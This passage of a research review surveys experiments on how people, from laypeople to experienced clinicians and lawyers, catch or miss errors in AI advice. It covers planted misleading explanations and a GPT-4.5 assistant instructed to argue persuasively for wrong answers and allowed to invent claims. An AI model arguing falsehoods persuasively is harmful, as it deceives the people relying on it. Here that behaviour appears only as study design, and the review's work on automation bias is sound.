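Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested people with much less skill, 111 medical students who had not started their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. A third worked alone, a third saw a correct AI-generated explanation with each question, and a third saw a misleading one. The misleading explanations often started from accurate premises and drew a false conclusion.

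Solan (2026) reports the trial's results in a news article, *Study*. Students working alone got 21% right, students given correct explanations got 23%, and students given misleading explanations got 9%. Exam questions of this type usually have about five options, so the students working alone did roughly as well as someone guessing. The trial is therefore a fairly clean test of reviewers with no unaided skill.

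It is odd that correct explanations helped so little. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted, so students chose that option about 64% of the time. If students had deferred to the correct explanations as readily, they would have scored about 64%, not 23%. Perhaps the misleading explanations pushed one option harder than the correct ones did. Teng and colleagues conclude that AI falsehoods harm beginners more than correct guidance helps them, but this may depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the two sets of explanations. The harm also varied a lot between questions. On the most persuasive ones, 82% of the misled students chose the targeted wrong answer, compared with 18% of those working alone. On the less persuasive ones, 42% did, compared with 23%.

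Students' average confidence on a three-point scale rose from 1.42 without an explanation to about 1.9 with one, whether or not the explanation was correct. Students in the misleading group were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* points out that feeling uncertain prompts students to seek advice. Misleading explanations may therefore stop a junior doctor from referring a case as well as from solving it.

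In an experiment on reading X-rays, the effect of AI feedback differed between students and other participants only when the feedback was wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points both among students and among participants as a whole. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points among students and by 4.8 points among all participants, students included.

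### What an explanation adds

In Teng's trial, the wrong advice and the explanation came together. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated them. In this study, 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital each answered 15 prescribing questions with five possible drugs, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Every student got advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that chose the right drug 73% of the time. The model made enough errors that the researchers did not plant any. About half of the students, chosen at random, also saw the model's reasoning.

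Before and after seeing the advice, students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the net effect was a gain of 3.3 points. (Both groups received advice, so the 4.9 points are the extra cost of explaining wrong advice, on top of whatever the wrong advice itself cost.)

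Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers, and that readers take fluency as a sign of accuracy. They used how far students shifted their percentages to estimate how accurate the students thought the explained advice was. Students treated the advice as 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. They discounted the wrong advice a little, but still trusted it more than the system's overall record justified.

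Having the AI state its uncertainty, an obvious remedy, made matters worse. Half of the students saw advice in the form "70% this drug, 30% that one" instead of a single recommendation. For them, adding an explanation to wrong advice lowered scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw one drug named. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the percentages left students unsure and the explanation then led them to the wrong drug.

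Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave 101 American radiologists, averaging 13.6 years of medical experience, 20 difficult cases with scans and asked them to type a diagnosis. Some worked alone. Others saw output from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step version clearly helped, raising accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone and by 7.2 points over the bare diagnosis.

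Part of that second gain may have come from better advice, because the step-by-step version was right in 16 of the 20 cases and the bare diagnosis in 15. The gain was also not statistically significant at the usual threshold once Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Both found that explanations help on average. Khanna and colleagues also split the results by whether the AI was right, and found the harm in the quarter of cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues think that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. That is plausible for specialists, who can compare each step with what they know, but a student may not know enough to do so.

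### Does experience help?

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, broke their results down by years of clinical work. They showed 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it, or had an acute infection. The participants then saw the same pictures in a different order, with probabilities from an AI system that one of the researchers had made up. The system was right about 18 pictures and wrong about three.

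| Clinical experience | Correct on the three pictures, without AI | Correct on the same three, with wrong AI advice | Wrong on the other 18, despite correct AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 19% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 17% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 13% |

Doctors with 11 or more years of practice lost the most accuracy, 20 points, but still did best. The students' accuracy halved, while accuracy in both of the more experienced groups fell by a little over a third. The most experienced doctors therefore seem to have been no harder to mislead than those with six to ten years of practice. They still did better because they were more accurate to begin with. However, there were only three pictures, so one unusual eardrum could have changed the pattern, and these three were harder than the others even without AI.

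In 322 cases across the whole sample, a participant diagnosed the picture correctly and then saw wrong AI advice. In 174 of those cases (54%), the participant switched to a wrong answer.

The fictitious system was right 86% of the time, but participants using it were right only 75% of the time, and even the most experienced group reached only 80%. They fixed few of the system's errors and lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice. With a system this accurate, review helps only if the share of wrong answers that reviewers fix is more than six times the share of correct answers they override. For the most experienced doctors it was just under three times, and for the students the two shares were equal. Experience made the reviewers better, but on these 21 pictures, accepting all the AI's answers without review would still have been more accurate.

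### Laypeople, students and doctors looking at skin

The largest of these experiments, on skin disease, tested 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care doctors. Xu, Hu and colleagues reported it in 2025 in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

The laypeople looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. When the AI was right, its prediction raised accuracy by 8.6 points on its own and by 13.4 points with a written explanation. When it was wrong, its prediction lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on its own and by 21.1 points with an explanation.

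Xu and colleagues took diagnoses from a separate model and instructed a language model, GPT-4V, only to give reasons for them. In one case the diagnosis was melanoma, but the mole was harmless, if unusual-looking. The explanation included the observation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". That is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and laypeople had no way of knowing that it was not conclusive here. An assistant that was free to mention evidence against the diagnosis might have misled fewer of them.

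Doctors had the much harder task of naming the disease, with up to three guesses, from photographs covering 34 conditions. Wrong AI advice had very little effect on their accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu as saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion.

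That may be true, but the comparison does not establish it. The two groups did different tasks, and without AI the doctors' first guess was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. They also left a lot of good advice unused. The AI was right in about 79% of the cases they saw, but with its help their first guess was right in only about a third, and their top three guesses included the right answer only about 60% of the time. Some of what looks like resistance to bad advice may have been reluctance to put any AI suggestion first.

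Because of the problem with the two tasks, Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students were more deferential, by about 7 percentage points. This is better evidence, but the study counted participants as deferential if they got no image right when the AI was wrong. A student who ignored the AI and wrote down a different wrong disease each time would also count. On a task this hard, the measure mixes following the AI with not knowing the answer.

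The same definition weakens another finding, that the most deferential people did worst without AI. Among laypeople, the deferential group had an unaided accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others. But the definition itself produces part of this gap, because people who are good at spotting melanomas are more likely to correctly judge at least one of the two cases the AI got wrong, and so not be counted as deferential.

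The paper's estimates do not support the claim in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, that resistance to wrong advice "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". People with 10 to 20 years of medical experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, by about 16 points. Neither those with five to ten years nor the few with more than 20 differed reliably from the group with one to three years. Among the doctors alone, years of experience did not reliably predict how much their accuracy changed after they saw the AI's advice.

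Two other things predicted deference better: how much people said they knew about skin disease, and their score on a test of three puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, in which the obvious answer is wrong. Each extra correct answer was associated with a chance of being deferential about 4 percentage points lower. So knowing the subject and habitually checking one's first thought may matter more than length of experience.

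The people classed as novices in these studies include laypeople, students before their clinical years, students who scored low among their classmates, and qualified radiologists who are new to mammograms. Hardly any of them resemble the never-skilled reviewer people worry about, who would have a licence, years on the wards and plenty of confidence, but would have let AI do much of the reasoning during that time. If years of experience are a poor guide to who catches errors, an employer could not rely on seniority to identify such a person.

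### When skilled people lose more

Khanna and colleagues grouped their students by performance and confidence. Those they call "humble experts" scored well but were suitably uncertain. Explanations raised this group's scores by 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 12.4 points when it was wrong, a small net loss at the model's actual accuracy. Students who scored badly but were very confident gained 9.9 points from explanations and lost far less when the AI was wrong.

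This seems to count against the view that skill protects a reviewer, but the result is partly arithmetic, as with the Swedish doctors. Weak students were often wrong before they saw the AI's advice, so wrong advice could not make those answers worse, while strong students had correct answers to give up. The result shows that an explanation can remove much of a competent person's advantage, which is worrying, but it does not show that competent students missed more errors than weak ones. The "experts" were also medical students, not experienced doctors.

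People who are competent but unsure may still be vulnerable to wrong advice. A good student who thinks the answer is probably drug A, but is not sure, has good reason to listen to an adviser. Being well calibrated makes a person more willing to change their mind, which is usually good but is harmful when the adviser is wrong and persuasive.

Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, report a more encouraging result. They randomly assigned 68 German medical students to diagnose three written cases using ordinary resources, either with or without GPT-4o. Students with GPT-4o got 77.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for the others. GPT-4o's first choice was right 71.6% of the time, so the students who used it also did better than the model alone.

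Thirty-four students each consulted the model about three cases, for a total of 102 consultations. The model's first diagnosis was wrong in 29 of them, and the students ended up with the right answer in 14 of those. They also turned eight of its 73 correct diagnoses into wrong ones, so they finished with six more correct diagnoses than the model had at first.

All but one of the model's 29 errors came from a single case, a 20-year-old woman who had had symptoms of rheumatoid arthritis for four months. The model usually diagnosed juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before the age of 16. Most of the students could diagnose this case themselves, and they did better on it than the model, but consulting the model made them less accurate. Beforehand, 25 of the 34 had the right diagnosis. Afterwards only 18 did, and 13 had chosen the juvenile disease, which only one of them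 had considered most likely before.

Two students who had the right diagnosis asked the model what the age limit was for the juvenile disease, and then kept their answer. They did not need to know the limit to catch the error, but they did need to suspect that the disease had one.

The model still helped students with another of the cases, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. With the model, 85.3% of students made the right diagnosis, while nobody in the control group did. But the model was usually right about this disease, so the students had almost no errors to catch.

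### Warned and trained, but still misled

People who know that AI makes mistakes can still miss them. Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. According to NEJM Clinician, each worked through six invented cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other group's. The physicians given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

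The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to bad AI advice. It had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so the lower score reflects both the harm done by bad advice and the loss of the good advice that the other group received.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, July 2026) reports on a class of 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, discussed it with a chatbot, and ranked the diagnoses again. Sixty-five improved, 26 got worse, and 94 stayed the same.

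The researchers also asked the students how much the AI had influenced them. Both those who improved and those who got worse reported more influence than those who stayed the same. So the students could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. This is a problem for any policy that relies on reviewers to report when an AI system has misled them. The students with the lowest initial scores gained most. But this was a single teaching exercise without a control group, and people who do badly on a first attempt tend to do somewhat better on a second anyway.

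Errors were far more frequent in most of these experiments than they would be in a good current system. The misled students in Teng's trial saw only bad explanations, and in the other studies with known error rates the AI was wrong between about one-seventh and one-third of the time. The language models were all from the GPT-4 generation. Frequent errors might make people more alert, in which case the experiments overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. Newer models may also make different kinds of mistakes, which could be easier or harder to notice.

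### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Half made their own diagnosis and then saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's output together with the photograph, then reconsidered their answer with the output hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both conditions, among both laypeople and doctors.

Among doctors who received written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when it gave its diagnosis first. Xu and colleagues take this as clear evidence for letting clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's account describes the increase as the weak point in the doctors' resistance. Letting clinicians commit first is a sensible idea, but this experiment provides weak evidence for it, because each of its eight conditions had only about 19 doctors, and a 19-point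 difference amounts to three or four people. Among laypeople, the increase averaged 8.4 points and was not statistically significant.

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, studied how trainees respond to AI output after recording their own judgments. Ten Romanian radiology residents with three to twelve months of breast imaging experience rated mammograms of 223 breasts. Four weeks later, they rated them again, this time with their earlier ratings and the output of a commercial AI system in front of them.

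The residents changed only 9.7% of their 2,230 ratings. When two experts had agreed that a breast looked suspicious enough to need action, the residents flagged it 72.0% of the time on their own and 82.3% with AI. They did not raise noticeably more false alarms with AI.

These residents look much steadier than the inexperienced readers of 2023, who often abandoned the correct category. This may be partly because the residents could see their own ratings on the screen. But Cîrlig and colleagues used a real product and planted no errors, so their residents saw a far smaller share of wrong suggestions than 12 in 40. They also had no group that looked at the images a second time without AI, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look. The study gives some reassurance about ordinary use but little evidence of how many errors residents would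 catch.

### Cases with an answer key

Nearly all of these cases had one right answer, determined by an exam board, a biopsy or a panel of specialists. The mammogram categories are the closest to an exception, because their standard was what two experts agreed on. The case of the 80-year-old with atrial fibrillation and a bleed near the surface of the brain has no established right answer.

One of Khanna's sample questions shows how an exam can turn a case that calls for weighing the options into one with a single correct answer. A 68-year-old man has had a heart attack. His "bad" cholesterol is somewhat above target, and his triglycerides, another blood fat, are far above it. Which drug should he have first? The AI gave a 70% probability to atorvastatin, which mainly lowers cholesterol, and 30% to fenofibrate, which mainly lowers triglycerides, with respectable reasons for both. A doctor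 might want to ask about the man's diet, his alcohol intake and whether he already takes a statin. Only one answer counts as correct on the exam, and the researchers scored students by how much probability they put on it.

Some of the findings probably still apply to ambiguous cases. Teng's misleading explanations paired accurate premises with bad conclusions, much like advice that lists the stroke score, the location of the bleed and the MRI findings and then recommends the blood thinner. Students who could not judge the argument mostly went along with it and felt more confident. They seem unlikely to do better in a case where no textbook contains the answer. They might well do worse, because the two German students could at least look up an age limit, while a junior doctor has no single number to look up for how much the iron staining should count.

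In these experiments, experienced doctors caught more errors largely because they were more likely to know the answer, and their lead was sometimes modest. An ambiguous case may have no single right answer, and two specialists can disagree about it. Experience might help more in such cases, since experienced doctors have a better idea of what the advice has left out, or it might help less. The eardrum and mammogram results don't show which, and the very experienced radiologists' 45.5% doesn't measure how often they would catch bad advice on hard judgment calls.

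The skin study hints that human reviewers have something to offer in unusual cases. Xu and colleagues compared the photographs that the AI got right and people most often got wrong with those that the AI got wrong and people most often got right. The AI tended to do better when the signs of disease were subtle, and people tended to do better when symptoms were atypical or the picture contained something unexpected. This pattern is the researchers' own interpretation of a few examples, so it is a suggestion for further work. Noticing that something is atypical also requires a fairly good idea of what is typical, and a reviewer who had always received the diagnosis along with the picture might not have one.

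The scoring also gives no credit for calling an ambiguous case unresolved or referring it to someone else, which good reviewers often do. Xu and colleagues asked the doctors whether they would send each patient to a dermatologist or for a biopsy, but judged accuracy by the diagnosis. A junior who looked at a photograph, thought the AI's diagnosis was odd and wanted a specialist to see the patient would have done the job well, but the answer counted as wrong if the junior could not also name the disease.

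## Experiments in law, teaching and general reasoning

Law looks like a better field than medicine for studying ambiguous cases, because a good legal memo often concludes that the answer is uncertain, and a grader can give credit for that. Several randomised experiments with law students have measured mainly the quality of the work and how long it took. Hardly any measured how many of the AI's errors the students caught.

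### Law students working with AI

*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) tested students on law school exams with and without GPT-4. The model helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance on realistic legal tasks. GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where it helped, the weakest students gained most. They would gain most if they handed in something close to the model's own work, so their gains are not evidence that they could judge that work.

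*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring missed errors. In the trial, 127 law students completed six assignments without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a tool that bases its answers on a library of legal sources. Both tools improved overall quality in four of the six assignments, but the evidence that they improved accuracy was mixed. *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (LawNext, 2025) reports 11 hallucinations (plausible but false output, such as an invented case) in the work done with o1-preview and three in the work done with Vincent AI.

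These are the errors students missed, so counting them does not show what share they caught. Eleven remaining hallucinations could be 11 out of 12 or 11 out of 200. Many hallucinations are also false statements about sources, which a careful novice can catch by checking the sources.

A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota included a task much closer to review. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the design. About 100 students had 75 minutes to combine five sources into a statement of an unfamiliar legal rule, and one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for this. Without AI, everyone then answered six closed-book questions and spent up to an hour writing a second memo that applied the rule to a client's problem. Finally, they had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini.

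Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that the students who started with AI wrote better first memos and also did better on the client's problem, which everyone worked on without AI. The researchers had predicted that early AI use would weaken comprehension, but it didn't. This counts against the simplest version of the worry about never-skilling. However, students could consult their first memos while working on the client's problem, so some of the advantage may have come from better notes. Students couldn't use notes on the closed-book test, but it had only six questions. The researchers also warn that years of AI use could harm skills.

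In the revision task, weaker drafts often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. If good analysts accepted changes that damaged their work, their review failed. But some of this pattern would appear anyway, because a memo that gets an unusually high mark once will tend to get a lower one the next time. No group revised without AI, so the size of this effect is unknown.

In *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to assess. AI highlighting cut their time by about 30% with no measured loss of quality, while one-sentence AI summaries made no difference. They also describe an earlier study in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries for correctness, which is a reviewer's job. Highlighting the words the model had weighted most heavily cut the checking time from 148 seconds to 83 and increased the employees'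 trust. Faster checks and greater trust are improvements only if people still find the errors, which checking time doesn't measure.

Experienced legal reviewers do overrule machines. Nielsen and colleagues discuss judges in Virginia who received a computed risk score for each nonviolent offender, intended to divert low-risk offenders from prison. The judges departed from the scores to be more lenient towards young defendants and less lenient towards Black defendants, and the overall incarceration rate did not fall. Sentencing decisions have no agreed correct answers, so nobody can calculate how often the judges were wrong to override the scores, but it is hard to describe these departures as simply correcting the machine.

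The gap in measurement extends beyond law. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) tabulates 18 studies of people using AI for practical tasks. All 18 examined whether people relied on the output, but only six examined whether they checked it and two whether they became sceptical of it. For law, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that under professional guidance, lawyers should assess how reliable their AI tools are, but no methods exist for doing so.

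Law students' reports of their own checking are weak evidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had repeatedly encountered fabricated citations rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who had never encountered one. Being fooled by a fabricated citation may teach people to check, but people who check more also find more fabrications.

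### When following the AI pays

Novices can miss more errors than experienced people and still get more cases right. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Praise counted as effective if it was specific and acknowledged effort rather than talent. Everyone took a short training module, then judged 20 responses without AI and 80 with advice from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time.

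When GPT-4 was wrong, the novices were also wrong 74.4% of the time and the tutors 66.0%. But overall the novices got 74.7% right and the tutors, who rejected more of its good advice, got 71.2%. These overall figures include the round without AI. With AI, the novices got about 75.5% right and the tutors 71.6%, so both groups would have done better by accepting all of GPT-4's advice.

In 100 cases with AI, the novices let through about two more of its errors than the tutors did, but rejected about six fewer of its correct answers. The novices therefore did better overall if the two kinds of mistake do similar harm. They did worse if a missed AI error does more than about three times as much harm as a rejected correct answer. They would also do worse if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%, assuming people kept treating its advice the same way. Deferring is therefore sensible for a tutoring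 company sorting feedback messages. Before deferring, a hospital deciding about blood thinners after a brain bleed would have to know how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and in ambiguous cases it usually knows neither.

Without AI, the novices scored 71.4% and the tutors 69.6%, which is not a reliable difference, so the study does not compare skilled reviewers with unskilled ones. The tutors may have overruled the AI more because they thought of themselves as experts, but Chen and colleagues did not test that.

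Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied perceived expertise, which is how expert people feel, as distinct from their qualifications. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate. People who rated themselves as experts still accepted less of it as the session went on. When the AI withheld advice on some decisions, self-rated experts accepted more of the advice they did get, while people with low perceived expertise tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues think that repeatedly reconciling the advice with their own opinions had tired the self-rated experts. Because none of the advice was bad, the experiment cannot show who catches errors, but it suggests that a confident reviewer may overrule an AI system without noticing anything wrong.

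### Before and after bad advice

A better test of expertise records people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice. This separates people who gave up a correct answer from those who never had one. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) applied this method to existing data, looking only at cases where the AI was wrong.

In a set of judgments about art, 244 non-experts were right on 51.2% of the misleading cases before seeing the advice and 34.0% afterwards. In a dermatology task, the accuracy of 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years' experience in the field fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. The second drop was less than half the first, but expertise may not explain the difference, because the two groups did different tasks.

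Liu treats the gap as purely descriptive because the tasks and the participants both differed. The bad advice about art may have been more persuasive, or the art questions may have left people less sure of their correct answers. Equal starting scores do not rule out either explanation. To isolate the effect of expertise, an experimenter would have to give experts and non-experts the same cases with the same advice. Each person also saw only five misleading cases.

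When people in the dermatology group were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time on average, compared with 31% in the art group. Some of the dermatology group's resistance to bad advice may therefore have been resistance to advice in general. Within the art group, people who did best on misleading cases tended to do worse on cases where the AI was right.

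In Liu's reanalysis of a logical reasoning experiment, a tutorial reduced the error in people's estimates of their own performance by about a third, among those who had misjudged it. But it did not noticeably improve their answers when the AI was wrong. People can know that they are mediocre reasoners and still not know which advice to reject.

### Saying "I don't know"

When no protocol settles a case, either accepting or rejecting the AI's output can be premature. The reviewer needs to hold off long enough to look for what is missing or to refer the case. Someone eventually has to decide whether the 80-year-old with the brain bleed gets a blood thinner, but a specialist will get to make that decision only if the junior admits to not knowing, which a junior who always feels able to answer won't do.

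*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in all. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues counted "I don't know", blank and nonsense responses as declining to answer, but not hesitant guesses.

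| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
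| 4: AI answer shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Across the experiments that scored correctness, people with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it, so the AI must have led some of them to give up answers they would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

It also made their confidence a much worse guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, people working without AI and with no money at stake rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right. With AI, average confidence rose to 75.9 and accuracy fell to 10%.

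Paying for accuracy helped a little. Participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the third experiment, where a reminder of these payments appeared before every question, they asked the AI for help less often, and their accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%. But under these rules, the average person with AI would still have lost about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about three cents for a person without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined to answer. It did not reliably do so, and AI had a much larger effect than money.

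Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was wrong. That does not quite follow, because the participants did not know it was wrong, and someone who expects an AI model to know about films has a decent reason to answer once it has supplied an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it is untested whether the willingness to decline falls as far when the AI is usually right.

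This objection makes the participants look less foolish, but it doesn't help a reviewer much. A doctor whose AI system has been right all month also has a decent reason to trust it on the one patient it has misjudged. The doctor's uncertainty might have been the only warning, and in these experiments the AI's answer mostly removed the participants' uncertainty.

Unlike ambiguous cases, the film questions had right answers that the participants didn't know, so "I don't know" was an admission of ignorance. In the contract example, a lawyer who tells the client that the courts are divided is reporting something they know. A novice might say "I don't know" because they have never heard of consequential loss, while an expert says that nobody knows yet. The experiments are mainly relevant to the novice's problem. They also did not compare people with different levels of skill, so they cannot show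 whether expertise preserves the willingness to hold off on answering.

### Assistants that were always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn from experience which assistants to distrust, which would reduce the damage from bad advice over time. Students first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and got about 49% right on average, no better than chance. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

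The table gives the share of students whom the assistant persuaded in that last conversation. In the first two experiments, the conversation was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the assistant was right about half the time. In the third, it was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong.

| Last question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
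|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers became warier of the bad assistant. Without that feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference to how wary students were, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Reviewers of ambiguous cases are usually in the same position as the students without feedback, because they seldom learn whether the advice was good.

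In each of the first two experiments, students who were more confident beforehand were harder to persuade. Without feedback, the bad assistant persuaded 89% of the unsure students and 48% of those who had been about 95% confident in a correct answer. The size of that difference means little, because the figures come from separate experiments and the assistant was sometimes right in the first. The results fit the view that a reviewer needs some independent grasp of the answer, although having one did not stop nearly half of the confident students from giving up a correct answer.

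Students who got no feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong somewhat more often than the always-right one, but they didn't act on the suspicion. This is probably a concern for hospitals that rely on junior staff to speak up when an AI system seems wrong.

Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, so these rates are probably higher than an ordinary assistant would achieve. In the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 42% of students when it could argue its case, compared with 17% when it only stated an answer.

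An AI's good record can also mislead people. Liu reanalysed a chess experiment in which, for one group, the AI's advice went from 80% right to 20% right after the first 20 of 30 trials. The share of good final moves fell from about 70% to 21%, then rose to 33% in the last five trials. The players' own first choices did not get noticeably worse, so the drop came from how they used the advice.

### A choice with several defensible answers

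One experiment did use a question without a single right answer. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical stocks. The researchers had disguised the companies' names and chosen stocks whose real market data supported several rankings. After talking to an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, each investor ranked the stocks again.

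Overall, 47% of investors changed their ranking. The share was 59% when the AI tailored its arguments to the investor's circumstances and values and 35% when it did not, although the evidence and the recommended ranking were the same. Investors noticed the tailoring and said it had influenced them more, but they did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy.

Less experienced investors seemed easier to sway, which fits the worry about unskilled reviewers. But that result is exploratory, and experience was self-reported, so it may reflect how expert the investors felt rather than how skilled they were. Changing a ranking was also not necessarily a mistake, since the new one might be as defensible as the old one.

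If the AI made an error, it was arguing for a single ranking when the evidence left the matter open. A good reviewer would have pointed that out, but the task required everyone to submit a ranking. Investors' average confidence in their rankings rose whether or not the AI tailored its arguments, although the evidence still supported several rankings.

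## Experiments on whether working with AI builds or blocks skill

Experiments with wrong advice study people with whatever skill they already have. To find out whether learning with AI leaves people with less skill, researchers have to study them while they are still learning. They usually assign people at random to practise a task with or without AI, then test everyone without it.

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is the change that remains after a delay and under different conditions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that either can improve without the other. Practice often teaches more when it feels hard, because the learner has to remember things, notice mistakes and fix them. An AI system that takes over those parts could improve performance while reducing learning.

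### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers who had never used Trio to learn it. Trio is a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

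Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme produced the study, reports that developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic describes the developers as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Developers without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The study therefore shows that people who can already program may learn a new tool less well with AI. It cannot establish whether someone who had never learned to program without AI would lose more or learn different things.

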